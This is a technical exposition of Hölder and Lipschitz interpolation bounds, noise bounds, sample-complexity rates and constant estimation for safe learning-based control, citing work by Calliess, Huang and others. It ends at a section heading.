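This example keeps the readings of 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.8 at x = 1, with E = 0.1, but assumes H = 1 and α = 1/2 instead of L = 1. The reading at 0 places f(0.4) within 0.1 + √0.4 ≈ 0.73 of 1.0, and the reading at 1 places it within 0.1 + √0.6 ≈ 0.87 of 1.8. Together they give the band [0.93, 1.73], with a half-width of about 0.40, twice the 0.20 of the Lipschitz band.

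The band is wider because d^α exceeds d at every distance below 1. Each upper limit has a cusp at its data point where the Lipschitz limit had a V, so it rises very steeply near the point and more gradually farther away.

A distant reading also narrows the bounds less under the Hölder condition. Suppose the reading at 1 had been 2.2, the most that either assumption permits. Under the Lipschitz condition, the function would have to climb at its maximum rate all the way, so f(0.4) would be exactly 1.5. Under the Hölder condition, the half-width at 0.4 would still be 0.20. A function with H = 1 and α = 1/2 can make more than half of this climb in the first or last third of the distance, so two readings never determine its values between them.

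The comparison reverses far from the data. At x = 5, the original readings give a half-width of about 1.8 under the Hölder condition and 4.1 under the Lipschitz condition, because the Hölder condition with H = 1 is stronger at distances above 1. The distance at which the two conditions cross depends on the unit of length. If the engineer switches from metres to centimetres, a Lipschitz constant of 1 becomes 0.01, while a Hölder constant of 1 with α = 1/2 becomes 0.1, so a value of H can be interpreted only with its exponent and unit.

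For a safety threshold h, a data point certifies every input within

((y_i − E − h)/H)^(1/α)

of it, provided that y_i − E ≥ h. With h = 1, the reading of 1.8 certifies a radius of 0.49, compared with 0.7 before. When α = 1/2, doubling the proven margin quadruples the radius, so cautious settings with large margins are even more valuable as starting points than they were under the Lipschitz condition.

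Input errors also need different handling from the Lipschitz case, where Lδ was added to the noise. If the true input lies within δ of the recorded one, the limits become y_i ± (E + H · (d(x, x_i) + δ)^α). Adding Hδ^α to the noise instead would give valid limits, but they would be wider than necessary because (d + δ)^α is smaller than d^α + δ^α. With δ = 0.05, the half-width at x = 0.4 is 0.44 using the formula above and 0.63 using the added Hδ^α.

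### Converting a Lipschitz constant

Let Δ be the diameter of the domain, the largest distance between any two inputs. For an L-Lipschitz function,

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x')^(1−α) · d(x, x')^α ≤ L · Δ^(1−α) · d(x, x')^α,

so the function is Hölder continuous with H = L · Δ^(1−α). No smaller constant works for every such function, because one that climbs at the full rate L across the whole domain reaches the limit. Lowering the exponent while leaving the constant alone is a mistake whenever Δ exceeds 1. On an interval of length 4, a function with L = 1 can change by 4, but H = 1 with α = 1/2 permits a change of only 2. The conversion gives the correct H = 2.

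Converting a Lipschitz bound to a Hölder bound discards information, so an engineer who trusts L has no reason to do it. In the one-parameter car example, L = 4 and the range has length 1, so H is also 4. Under the Lipschitz condition, a lap with a guaranteed margin of 1.1 metres certified settings within a radius of 0.275. With α = 1/2, the radius shrinks to (1.1/4)² ≈ 0.076, and the lap certifies at most 15% of the range instead of 55%.

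Calliess gives another conversion, which also works on unbounded domains. If the function's values never differ by more than B, then max{L, B} is a valid Hölder constant for every exponent. The same facts give a smaller constant, H = B^(1−α) · L^α, because the change in the function's value between two inputs is at most B and at most L · d, and therefore at most their weighted geometric mean, B^(1−α) · (L · d)^α. For L = 4, B = 1, Δ = 1 and α = 1/2, this constant is 2, while the other two formulas both give 4.

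### Functions that need the weaker condition

A Hölder exponent α below 1 is needed when a function's slope grows without limit. A kink alone does not require one, since |x| has a kink at zero and still satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. Calliess used α = 1 when he tested his method on a model of an aircraft's rolling motion that contains terms such as |x_1| · x_2. He notes that a Lipschitz constant for this model would be easy to derive on any bounded region if the coefficients were known.

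Braking is an everyday example. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at a constant 8 metres per second squared has a speed of √(400 − 16s) after s metres, and it stops after 25. It would hit an obstacle 24 metres away at 4 metres per second, and one 24.99 metres away at 0.4. The impact speed as a function of the available distance is infinitely steep at 25 metres, where a collision becomes avoidable. The function satisfies the Hölder condition with α = 1/2 and H = √16 = 4.

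Contact between elastic bodies produces other exponents. Under Hertz's law, the force on an elastic sphere pressed against a flat surface grows with the indentation to the power 3/2, so force as a function of indentation has a finite Lipschitz constant L on any bounded range. Indentation grows with force to the power 2/3, so the largest valid Hölder exponent for indentation as a function of force is α = 2/3 near first contact.

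Optimal-value functions, which give the best achievable result for each situation, also often contain square roots. The shortest time in which a crane can move a load a distance s, from rest to rest with acceleration at most a, is 2√(s/a). Optimization does not always introduce a square root. Calliess shows that the maximum of several functions with the same Hölder exponent is Hölder continuous with that exponent and the largest of their constants. The car's largest sideways deviation on a lap is the maximum of its deviations at the recorded moments, so its constant is at most the largest constant for any single moment. Square roots typically appear when the set of allowed choices changes with the input. For example, the largest u with u² ≤ x is √x.

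Calliess also gives a rule for composed functions. If g has Hölder constant H_g and exponent α_g, and f has constant H_f and exponent α_f, then f(g(x)) has constant H_f · H_g^(α_f) and exponent α_f · α_g. An engineer can use this rule to derive the constant and exponent from physics, without data. For example, water leaves a tank at a speed of about 4.43 times the square root of its level, in metres and seconds. If the level depends on a pump setting with Lipschitz constant 0.25, then the outflow speed depends on that setting with H = 4.43 · √0.25 ≈ 2.2 and α = 1/2.

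Predictions several steps ahead apply the same function repeatedly, so the exponents multiply and uncertainty can grow quickly. With H = 1 and α = 1/2, an uncertainty of 0.0001 in the state can grow to 0.01 after one step, 0.1 after two and 0.32 after three. Small exponents also require denser data, and the number of samples needed rises steeply with the dimension.

### When the exponent is too high

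Choosing too low a Hölder exponent widens the band, but the band stays valid if the Hölder constant H is suitably enlarged. The guarantee breaks when the exponent is too high, and this happens close to the data, where a cautious algorithm takes its next step.

Suppose an engineer measures the impact speed in the braking example without error, at distances at least one metre apart. Between any two of these distances, the speed changes by at most 4 metres per second per metre, so all the readings are consistent with L = 4. At 25 metres the car just manages to stop, so the impact speed is zero. The Lipschitz bound then gives an impact speed of at most 0.4 metres per second at 24.9 metres, but the true speed is 1.26 metres per second.

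Raising the constant only moves the failure closer to the sample. With L = 40, the bound still fails at every distance within one centimetre below 25 metres. With α = 3/4 and H = 10, it fails within about 2.6 centimetres. If the exponent is right, some finite H is large enough, but on a continuous range of inputs no finite constant can compensate for an exponent that is too high. A finite constant can compensate on a finite list of settings, because the smallest spacing between them limits how steep the function can appear.

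Measurement noise can hide or soften the problem. If E exceeds the amount by which the function violates the assumed condition, the band may still contain the function by luck, and the consistency test will often pass. Neither outcome is evidence that the exponent is correct. In practice, α has to be chosen from knowledge of the mechanism, so it is worth looking for square roots and similar powers in the physics before choosing α = 1.

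### Any limit on change

Nothing so far requires a power law. Let ω(r), called a *modulus of continuity*, be any known limit on how much f can change over a distance r, so that

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ω(d(x, x')).

Replacing H · d^α with ω(d) in the bound functions gives a valid band, because each reading on its own implies that f(x) lies within E + ω(d(x, x_i)) of y_i. This step does not use the triangle inequality.

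The proof of tightness requires that ω(d(x, x')) ≤ ω(d(x, z)) + ω(d(z, x')) for any three inputs. The upper bound function u is itself a possible f only if it obeys the same limit on change as f, and the proof that it does uses this inequality. By a general result from Calliess, the inequality holds if ω is concave and nondecreasing, with ω(0) = 0.

Suppose an engineer believes that f changes by at most 0.2 over half a unit and at most 0.8 over a whole unit. The second limit is valid but looser than necessary, since two half-unit steps limit the change to 0.4. In general, the engineer can add up the limits for each step along a chain of inputs from x to x', and replace ω(d(x, x')) with the infimum of these sums over all chains. Every function that obeyed the old limit obeys the new one, and the new limit satisfies the triangle inequality, so the resulting band is tight. For ω(r) = r² on an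 interval, the new limit is zero, which repeats the earlier proof that only constant functions satisfy the condition with exponent 2.

A general modulus can also combine assumptions. The function √x on the interval from 0.0001 to 1 has Lipschitz constant L = 50, and it also satisfies the Hölder condition with H = 1 and α = 1/2. The Lipschitz limit is smaller only at distances below 0.0004. The modulus ω(r) = min(50r, √r) uses the smaller limit at each distance and is still concave. This requires no new software, because at each input the combined upper bound is the smaller of the two separate upper bounds, and the combined lower bound is the larger of the two lower bounds.

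A lower bound is enough to certify an input as safe, so safety needs only the one-sided condition f(x) ≥ f(x_i) − ω(d(x, x_i)). If this holds for every pair of inputs, swapping them gives the upper condition too, so the one-sided form is no weaker. It is useful when the limit depends on direction. Suppose the car's margin can fall by at most 4 metres per unit as a parameter increases, but by at most 1 metre per unit as it decreases. A guaranteed margin of 1.1 metres then certifies settings up to 0.275 above the tested one and up to 1.1 below it, which covers all of the range below it. The proof that this lower bound is tight still needs d to satisfy the triangle inequality, but d need not be symmetric.

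Discontinuous functions satisfy no Hölder condition and have no modulus of continuity that shrinks to zero with distance. Dry friction is the standard example. In the simplest model, the force switches direction as the velocity passes through zero. For any H, two velocities on opposite sides of zero violate the condition if they are close enough together.

If the engineer knows that jumps add at most J to the change in the function's value between any two inputs, they can still compute a band. Calliess treats such a function as a Hölder function plus a bounded error, which here can be as large as J/2. The error affects both the reading and the prediction, so the lower limit from data point i becomes y_i − E − J − H · d(x, x_i)^α at every other input. A measurement can then be used to certify other inputs only if it exceeds the threshold by at least E + J. This margin may be acceptable when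 the jumps come from a small friction force, but it makes the band useless for a robot arm that may or may not hit a wall.

### A separate rule for each input

One exponent for all inputs is wasteful when only some of them behave like square roots. Manzano, Muñoz de la Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Componentwise Holder inference for robust learning-based MPC*, consider the contribution of each input to each output separately. For one output, their condition is

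|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ H_1 · |x_1 − x'_1|^(α_1) + … + H_D · |x_D − x'_D|^(α_D),

where the subscripts number the coordinates and every exponent lies between 0 and 1. A function with several outputs has one such row of constants and exponents for each of them. Zuliani and colleagues, by contrast, use a single constant and a single exponent for the whole system.

With positive constants, the right-hand side is a sum of distances, one for each coordinate, so it is also a distance. The bound functions therefore remain valid and tight. If all exponents equal 1, the rule reduces to the weighted sum of coordinate differences that follows from bounds on the partial derivatives.

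Flow through a valve can be modelled as the valve opening times the square root of the tank level, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The componentwise rule then holds with both constants equal to 1 and exponents of 1 for the opening and 1/2 for the level. If only the opening changes, by 0.04, the rule bounds the change in flow by 0.04. With a single exponent, the bound would be at least 0.2, because the level requires an exponent of 1/2 and H has to be at least 1. In a case study, Manzano and colleagues report better control and a larger range of workable starting states than with methods that consider only nonlinear set membership.

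The extra freedom means justifying 2D parameters for each output instead of two. In *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas*, Sonzogni, Manzano and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicts blood glucose five minutes ahead from past glucose, meals and insulin. They set every exponent to 1 and fitted three constants per patient, one for each kind of input.

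A single constant can give a much looser bound. For the first patient, the single constant was 3.46, so a change of 100 picomoles in one insulin dose could alter the next glucose value by up to 346 milligrams per decilitre, far more than the width of the target range of 70 to 180. The fitted insulin constant of 0.29 reduces the possible change to 29.

It is not clear that 0.29 is a safe upper limit. Sonzogni and colleagues chose the constants that minimized prediction error on held-out data, while requiring every pair of readings to satisfy the componentwise condition. They also set a minimum of 0.09 for the insulin constant, and the fitted value was exactly that minimum for six of the eight patients. The pairwise check constrains only the sum of the three contributions, so when both meals and insulin differ between two readings, a larger meal constant can compensate for an insulin constant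 that is too small. Insulin is the only input the controller sets, and too small a constant would make its predicted effect on glucose look more certain than it is.

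## Statistical theory: how fast the bounds tighten with data

### Exact measurements and the covering radius

When measurements are exact, the half-width at any input is at most H · r^α, where r is the covering radius. The number of measurements needed for a given accuracy therefore depends on how many balls of radius r it takes to cover the input domain.

Suppose the domain is the D-dimensional unit cube, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and d is the max-norm distance, the largest difference in any single coordinate. Cutting each edge into k equal parts gives k^D small cubes, and one sample at the centre of each gives a covering radius of 1/(2k). If H = 1 and α = 1, a half-width of at most 0.1 everywhere requires a covering radius of at most 0.1, so k = 5 and the grid has 5^D points. If α = 1/2, the radius must be at most 0.01, so k = 50 and the grid has 50^D points. Lowering α from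 1 to 1/2 therefore raises the number of points from 5 to 50 in one dimension and from 625 to 6.25 million in four.

No other arrangement guarantees this accuracy with fewer points. The inputs within r of a sample fill a volume of at most (2r)^D, so covering the cube takes at least (1/(2r))^D samples, which is again 5^D or 50^D. If f is constant, any gap between samples widens the band by the full amount the continuity assumption allows.

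In the car experiment with three free parameters and L = 10, a half-width of 0.1 metres would require a covering radius of 0.01. If the margin barely varied, that would take more than 200,000 laps, even with exact measurements. Safe tuning is feasible because the lower bound only has to clear the threshold at the settings the engineer wants to try.

Randomly placed samples cover the cube less evenly than a grid. Getting at least one random sample into each of the 625 small cubes takes about 4,400 samples on average. The covering radius of random samples therefore shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/D), compared with n^(−1/D) for a grid.

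### What noise leaves behind

With noise, the half-width is at most E + H · r^α. Denser sampling shrinks the second term toward zero, but under worst-case noise the first can remain however much data is collected. For example, if every reading is exact, f + E and f − E both fit all the data. *Beyond Bounded Noise* gives a similar example for systems with unknown parameters. If the disturbance at each step equals the effect of a change in the parameters, no amount of data can separate the two.

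Random noise that reaches both ends of its range lets the band close. Suppose two readings lie within a distance ρ of x, one with an error within ε of −E and the other with an error within ε of +E. The first reading is at most f(x) + Hρ^α − E + ε. Adding E and a further Hρ^α for the distance gives

u(x) ≤ f(x) + 2Hρ^α + ε.

Similarly, the second reading gives l(x) ≥ f(x) − 2Hρ^α − ε. The half-width is therefore at most 2Hρ^α + ε, which does not involve E.

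Repeated readings at a single input show how fast the bounds can tighten. For n independent errors spread uniformly over [−E, E], the average half-width of the band is 2E/(n + 1). With E = 0.1, it is 0.01 after 19 readings and 0.001 after 199. The mean of the same readings has a standard error of 0.013 after 19 and 0.004 after 199. About ten times the data therefore narrows the band tenfold but reduces the standard error only about threefold. *Efficient estimation of functionals in nonparametric boundary models* (2014) similarly notes that when errors can only go one way, the most extreme reading estimates a constant at the best possible rate.

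### A noise bound that is too high

Suppose the errors never exceed E but a cautious engineer computes the band with a noise bound of E + c. This raises the upper bound by c everywhere and lowers the lower bound by c. The half-width stays at least c however much data is collected, because f + c and f − c both fit every reading to within E + c. One of the illustrations by Huang and colleagues has uniform noise of up to 0.5 and a band computed with a noise bound of 0.7, so its half-width can never fall below 0.2. Their midpoint prediction does not use the noise bound and still converges to f.

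An excessive L does less lasting damage than an excessive E, which more data cannot offset. It widens the band between samples, but that extra width disappears as the samples become denser. With exact measurements, doubling L multiplies the number of grid points required by 2^D, or 16 in four dimensions.

For safe learning, the lower bound can at best approach f − c, so no input with f(x) below h + c ever enters the safe set. If the best setting lies at the safety limit, as often happens when performance and safety conflict, the learner has to stop short of it.

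If the assumed noise bound is too low by c, the upper and lower bounds each move inward by c, and they cross wherever the correct half-width is less than c. *Beyond Bounded Noise* proves a similar result for its bound on the noise covariance. The parameter set shrinks to the true parameter value if the bound equals the true covariance, may never do so if the bound is too large, and eventually becomes empty if it is too small.

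### The rate under bounded random noise

How fast the band closes depends on how often the errors come close to their limits. Huang and colleagues describe this with two positive numbers, γ and η. For every sufficiently small ε, they assume

P(e_i > E − ε) > γε^η and P(e_i < −E + ε) > γε^η.

A small η means that errors near the limits are common. Uniform noise has η = 1, since the probability of landing within ε of a limit is ε/(2E). A sinusoidal error sampled at random times has η = 1/2, because it spends much of its time near its extremes. If a sensor's error is the sum of k independent uniform errors, η = k, because all k have to be near their limits at once for the sum to be near its limit.

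Truncated Gaussian noise also has η = 1, but its γ can be tiny. If the noise is truncated at three standard deviations, its density at the limits is about 1/38 that of uniform noise on the same interval, so getting equally close to a limit takes about 38 times as many readings. With truncation at four standard deviations, the factor exceeds 900.

Their Theorem 7 concerns the midpoint prediction. It assumes independent noise, a constant H at least as large as the true one, and samples drawn independently from a distribution whose density stays above some positive level throughout the domain. The domain has to be closed, bounded and convex, without extremely thin corners. The expected value of the largest error anywhere in the domain then shrinks at least as fast as

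(log n / n)^(α/(D + ηα)).

Corollary 8 extends this rate to the upper and lower bound functions if the engineer uses exactly the right E. Both results describe the limit of large n and do not specify the constant in front of the rate, so an engineer cannot use them to work out how many laps to drive.

The proof covers the domain with on the order of ρ^(−D) small balls of radius ρ, each containing on the order of nρ^D samples. In a ball with m samples, the probability that no error comes within ε of a given limit is at most (1 − γε^η)^m, or roughly exp(−mγε^η). Every ball has to contain errors near both limits, so mγε^η must be somewhat larger than the logarithm of the number of balls, which is the source of the log n.

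Once every ball contains such errors, the half-width is at most of order ρ^α + ε. The best choice makes ε proportional to ρ^α, since smaller balls would contain too few samples and the function could change too much within larger ones. The requirement then becomes nρ^(D + ηα) ≈ log n. Solving for ρ and raising it to the power α gives the rate in the theorem.

The same argument gives concrete numbers when, for example, L = 1, the noise is uniform with E = 0.1, and there is one input between 0 and 1. A half-width of 0.05 can be reached by dividing the input range into 80 intervals of length 0.0125 and taking 73 readings in each, for a total of 5,840. With a probability of more than 99%, every interval then contains at least one error within 0.025 of each noise limit, and the half-width is at most 2 · 0.0125 + 0.025 = 0.05 everywhere. Exact measurements would require only 10 readings. Fewer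 than 5,840 noisy readings may well suffice, since the argument ignores much of the data. The 99% applies only to the width, and the band contains f in every case.

### When averaging is faster

Huang and colleagues compare their rate with (log n / n)^(α/(D + 2α)), the classical rate that Charles Stone derived in 1982 for Gaussian-type noise. Gaussian processes and other kernel methods attain Stone's rate. Lipschitz interpolation converges asymptotically faster than this when η < 2 and slower when η > 2.

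The dividing line is at η = 2 because averaging m readings leaves an error of order m^(−1/2), while the most extreme of m errors comes within order m^(−1/η) of its limit. Stone's rate is proven optimal, but the proof requires noise that can take any real value, so a faster rate under bounded noise does not contradict it. Averaging methods do not generally benefit from hard noise limits. Huang and colleagues report that others have proved this for the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard kernel method, and expect it to hold for the other averaging methods.

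Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error multiplies the required data by 2^(D/α + η). For D = 4 and uniform noise, this factor is 2^5 = 32 when α = 1 and 2^9 = 512 when α = 1/2. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Data and method | D = 1, α = 1 | D = 4, α = 1 | D = 4, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements on a grid | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| Lipschitz interpolation, uniform noise (η = 1) | 4 | 32 | 512 |
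| Averaging methods, Gaussian-type noise | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Lipschitz interpolation, η = 3 | 16 | 128 | 2,048 |

In four dimensions, the amount of data needed to halve the bound depends mostly on the dimension and the Hölder exponent α. Knowing that the noise is uniform reduces this amount by a factor of two, while knowing that α is 1 rather than 1/2 reduces it by a factor of 16.

The comparison also assumes that the function is no smoother than the Hölder condition requires. If f has bounded second derivatives, Stone's theory gives a better rate, and halving the error in four dimensions takes about 16 times the data. A kernel method suited to such functions then converges faster than Lipschitz interpolation, even under uniform noise. The Lipschitz band cannot use this smoothness because its width depends only on the readings, L and E.

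Knowing the form of the function helps even more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, study linear systems, where only the entries of two matrices are unknown. Under uniform or truncated Gaussian noise, the diameter of the set of possible matrices shrinks roughly like 1/T after T time steps, so halving it takes about twice the data in any dimension. The error of least squares shrinks like 1/√T. The dimension still affects the constant, and more strongly than for least squares. This analysis assumes the same noise limit for every coordinate of the state. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* extends it to noise bounded by general convex sets.

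### Is the rate the best possible?

Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error but no matching lower limit for their exact setting, so a better method, or a better analysis of this one, could exist. They expect their rate to be optimal because it agrees with results on *boundary regression*, the problem of estimating a curve when all the readings lie on one side of it. The two problems are closely related because, under bounded noise, no reading lies below f − E, and the upper bound function is an estimate of that lower edge, raised by E.

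In *Adaptive function estimation in nonparametric regression with one-sided errors* (2013), Jirak, Meister and Reiss give the optimal rate for one input, and its exponent matches Theorem 7 with D = 1. In *Multivariate boundary regression models* (2020), Selk, Tillier and Marigliano derive rates for several inputs, which also agree with the theorem. Estimators in that field usually require η to set the neighbourhood size. For Hölder exponents up to 1, the estimator in *Hypotheses tests in boundary regression models* (2014) is the largest reading in such a neighbourhood. Lipschitz interpolation needs H and α but no neighbourhood size, because the term H · d^α limits the influence of distant readings.

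A short calculation supports the exponent for uniform noise. Suppose two functions differ only by a bump of height Δ. A reading under the bump distinguishes them only if its value is possible under one function and impossible under the other, which has a probability of at most Δ/(2E). The Hölder condition allows a bump as narrow as (Δ/H)^(1/α), so the expected number of distinguishing readings is proportional to n · Δ^(1 + D/α). When this number is well below 1, no method can reliably detect the bump. The smallest detectable Δ is therefore of order n^(−α/(D + α)), which matches the rate in Theorem 7 for η = 1 without the logarithm. Under Gaussian noise, Δ is squared instead of appearing to the first power, because a small shift in a bell curve is harder to detect than a reading that one function makes impossible. *Asymptotic Equivalence for Nonparametric Regression with Non-Regular Errors*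 (2011) attributes the difference between the two rates to this change.

### Data from a moving system

Theorem 7 requires random samples from the whole domain. In control, the inputs to f include the system's own recent outputs, so the data lie only where the system has been. Huang and colleagues treat this case in Corollary 9, where the next output is f(x_n) + e_n, x_n lists recent outputs and control inputs, and e_n is noise. If f and the control inputs are bounded and the noise reaches both its limits, the expected prediction error at the next input the system visits tends to zero.

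The proof again uses small balls, finitely many of which cover a bounded region. After some time, the system therefore visits only balls to which it keeps returning, and these fill up with data. That time can be arbitrarily late, so the corollary gives no rate. It also does not guarantee accuracy at inputs the system does not visit.

Corollary 11 recovers the full rate if, from any state, the system has a sufficient chance of reaching every part of the region within a fixed number of steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is difficult to verify in practice and call the corollary "essentially a theoretical result".

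### Choosing where to measure

An engineer who can choose the inputs can use the bounds to decide where to measure next. When the function can be measured at any input, the method in *Design of experiments for nonlinear system identification* (Karimshoushtari and Novara, 2020) takes each new sample where the band is widest.

The rule reaches any target half-width R above E after finitely many measurements. Each sample brings the half-width down to R or less at every input within (R − E)/L of it. Until the target is met, each new sample therefore lies more than (R − E)/L from all earlier ones, and a bounded domain has room for only finitely many such points. With L = 1 and R = E + 0.1 on the unit cube, the rule takes at most 10^D samples under the max-norm. A regular grid guarantees the same target with only 5^D samples, but the rule can stop much earlier when the measured values themselves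 narrow the band.

In Theorem 6, Karimshoushtari and Novara go further and claim that the half-width reaches E itself in finite time. This is not true in general. If f is flat over some region and the readings there have no error, the half-width between samples remains above E after any finite number of measurements. Their Corollary 1 avoids this problem because it concerns only targets strictly above E.

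For a dynamical system, the method picks a target near the current state where uncertainty is high, and steers the system there with model predictive control. Karimshoushtari and Novara simulated a system with one state and one input for 300 steps, with output noise of up to 0.01. The largest half-width was 0.568 with a sine wave as the input signal, 0.209 with white noise and 0.055 with their method. A numerical search given the true function and all the noise in advance reached 0.053. The root-mean-square prediction error was 0.021 with white noise and 0.006 with their method.

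The prediction errors are stronger evidence than the half-widths, which depend on constants estimated from the data. The noise bound of 0.01 also covers only noise in the outputs, although the model uses those noisy outputs as inputs too.

A second simulation shows why spreading out the control inputs is not enough. A standard design covered the range of two control inputs well but held each setting until the system had nearly settled, so most of the data came from close to equilibrium. A neural network trained on these data had an error of 0.115, compared with 0.043 for one trained on data from the set membership method.

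The method as it stands is unsuitable for safe learning. It assumes that the controller can drive the system from any state to any other, and that no permitted input sequence takes the state out of a bounded region. It also selects the inputs we know least about, which the lower bound often cannot certify. A safe learner can apply the rule only within its current safe set, so the sampling assumption of Theorem 7 fails on the whole domain.

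Some safe inputs can remain out of reach however long the learner continues. With a valid L and E, each measurement certifies a ball that contains only safe inputs, so the safe set can grow only through a connected region of safe inputs. If a band of unsafe inputs separates the starting point from a better safe region, measurements on the starting side can never certify that region. The learner needs a second known safe input there, or stronger knowledge about the function.

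## What data can and cannot reveal about the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound

Every guarantee so far depends on a valid Lipschitz constant L and a valid noise bound E. Measurements can show that either value is too small, but no number of measurements can show that it is large enough.

### Why measurements bound L only from below

For the readings of 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.8 at x = 1, with E = 0.1, the consistency condition requires L to be at least 0.6. The average slope of f between the two inputs is at most 0.8 + 2E = 1.0, but L may be larger because it must also bound any steeper slopes between them.

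To see that nothing limits those slopes, let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L_f that fits the data. Choose an input z with no sample within a distance r of it, a slope M, and a height a no larger than M · r. The tent-shaped bump

max(0, a − M · d(x, z))

is zero at every sample, so f plus the bump fits the data exactly as well as f does. Between z and the edge of the bump, a distance a/M away, the bump falls by a while f changes by at most L_f · a/M. The sum therefore has an average slope of at least M − L_f there. Since M can be any number, the data are consistent with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. The height a can be tiny, so knowing the range of f does not help.

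A steep bump threatens safety only if it is also large. If a dip has a slope of 100 but a depth of only 0.01, the engineer can allow for it in the same way as for small jumps. A dip of 0.5 halfway between two samples 0.1 apart needs a slope of about 10. L has to rule out dips like this one, and the evidence for L has to come from outside the data.

The one exception is when the engineer may choose only from a finite list of settings and has measured all of them. The largest value of (|y_i − y_j| + 2E)/d(x_i, x_j) is then a valid L. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes the converse point that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input. But once the engineer has measured every setting, there are no untested settings left to certify.

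Choosing the samples at random or adaptively does not help either. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) studies algorithms that search for a function's maximum using exact evaluations. It proves that for any such algorithm, number of evaluations and loss C, some Lipschitz function makes the algorithm miss the maximum by at least C with probability as close to 1 as desired.

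Without further assumptions, a finite number of readings cannot give even a high-probability upper bound on L. If the input range is divided into 10,000 cells, an algorithm that evaluates a constant function 100 times visits at most 100 of them, so at least one cell has at most a 1% chance of being visited. Adding a spike inside that cell, however tall, leaves at least 99% of runs unchanged. Any rule that computes an upper bound on L from the 100 readings will therefore usually return the same bound as it would for the constant function, and the spike can be made steeper than almost any such bound.

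### Refuting a pair of L and E

The data constrain L and E jointly. In the two-reading example, the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with the data is 0.8 − 2E. L = 0.5 is too small when E = 0.1 but becomes consistent once E reaches 0.15, and at E = 0.4 the readings are consistent with a constant function. An engineer who sees a violation therefore cannot tell from these two readings whether L or E is wrong.

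With more data, each pair of readings gives a lower bound on L. Plotted against E, this bound is a line with slope −2/d, where d is the distance between the two inputs. The highest line at each E gives the smallest consistent L. Suppose the engineer adds a reading of 1.15 at x = 0.05. Together with the reading at 0, it requires L to be at least 3 − 40E. This bound is stricter than the one from the readings at 0 and 1 when E is below about 0.058, and looser when E is above that value. Two readings at the same input give a vertical line, since E must be at least half their difference whatever L is.

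The smallest constant that passes the test is the worst choice for a guarantee. With L = 0.6 and E = 0.1, the upper and lower bounds at x = 0.4 are both 1.34. With L = 0.5 and E = 0.15, they are both 1.35. Each pair appears to determine f(0.4) exactly, but the values differ, so at most one can be right. In general, if L is the smallest consistent constant and greater than zero, two of the readings satisfy |y_i − y_j| = 2E + L · d(x_i, x_j). The band then has zero width along the line segment between their inputs, because only a function that rises at exactly the rate L can fit both readings.

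### Using the steepest observed slope

Strongin's rule, from global optimization, estimates L as the steepest slope between any two readings. With exact readings, this estimate never exceeds the smallest valid Lipschitz constant, L*, so users often multiply it by a factor above 1. A factor of 2 is enough only if the steepest observed slope is at least half of L*, which the data cannot confirm. For example, sin(2πx) is zero at 0, 0.5 and 1, so samples at those points give an estimate of zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

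Noise pushes the estimate the other way. Two readings 0.001 apart with errors of +0.1 and −0.1 can add 200 to the apparent slope, so the estimate tends to grow without limit as the samples become denser. Calliess corrects for this in a method called *lazily adapted constant kinky inference*, or LACKI. It estimates the constant by the largest value over all pairs of

(|y_i − y_j| − λ)/d(x_i, x_j)^α,

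or by a known lower limit, such as zero, if that is larger. With λ = 2E this is the smallest consistent constant. As readings arrive, the estimate can only rise.

If λ is at least 2E, the LACKI estimate never exceeds the true constant. This keeps the prediction stable, but a safe bound needs a constant at least as large as the true one. In one example, Calliess used the function |cos(2πx)| + x with uniform noise of up to 0.5 and α = 1/2. With λ = 0, the estimate was 128 and the band was far too wide to be useful. With the correct λ = 1, the estimate was 2.4, which gave a band that Calliess calls sensible. However, that estimate is too small, because the function rises by 1.15 between x = 0.25 and x = 0.45, which requires a constant of at least 2.57.

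The guarantees for LACKI concern its midpoint prediction. With λ = 2E, the prediction is Hölder continuous with the estimated constant H_est and passes within E of every reading, so it is within 2E of f at every sample. If r is the covering radius and H* the best Hölder constant, its error is therefore at most

(H_est + H*) · r^α + 2E

at every input. Since H_est cannot exceed H*, this is at most 2(H* · r^α + E), exactly twice the guarantee available to an engineer who knows H*. Huang and colleagues show that the error tends to zero in probability if the noise is random and reaches both its limits. LACKI can even learn continuous functions that satisfy no Hölder condition, provided λ is somewhat larger than 2E. The error then settles at or below 2E plus one and a half times the excess.

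These results guarantee that the prediction improves with data, but an engineer cannot use them to calculate a safe band without knowing H*, which appears in the error formula. Calliess's formula for the number of samples similarly requires L*. For exact readings at random inputs in the unit cube, with L* = 1, an error of at most 0.1 with 99% probability takes 255 samples in one dimension and about 19 million in four.

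Calliess also compared LACKI with Gaussian processes on artificial regression problems. With uniform noise of up to 0.5 and the correct λ, LACKI was more accurate and faster, and its largest error fell below the noise bound. Calliess does not claim that this holds in general.

Another of these tests shows the effect of setting the noise bound too high. The target was a smooth function on the unit square, sampled without noise, but λ was set to 1, which allows for an error of up to 0.5 in each reading. No two values of this function differ by as much as 1, so the estimated constant stayed at zero and the prediction stayed flat however much data arrived. With λ = 0, LACKI learned the function well.

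Raising E widens the band when L is fixed, but it lowers any estimate of L that subtracts 2E. An engineer who estimates L from data should therefore not use a padded noise bound in that calculation, even if the band uses one.

If the estimated Lipschitz constant L_est is smaller than the true constant L*, the possible error in the lower bound grows with distance from the data. A lower bound at x that comes from data point i can exceed f(x) by at most (L* − L_est) · d(x, x_i). With L* = 4 and L_est = 3, the bound may be too high by up to 0.02 at a distance of 0.02 from that data point, and by up to 0.2 at a distance of 0.2. Small steps therefore limit the error from a bad estimate, but the engineer still needs an upper limit on L* to know how large the error could be.

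### Estimates that aim above the observed slopes

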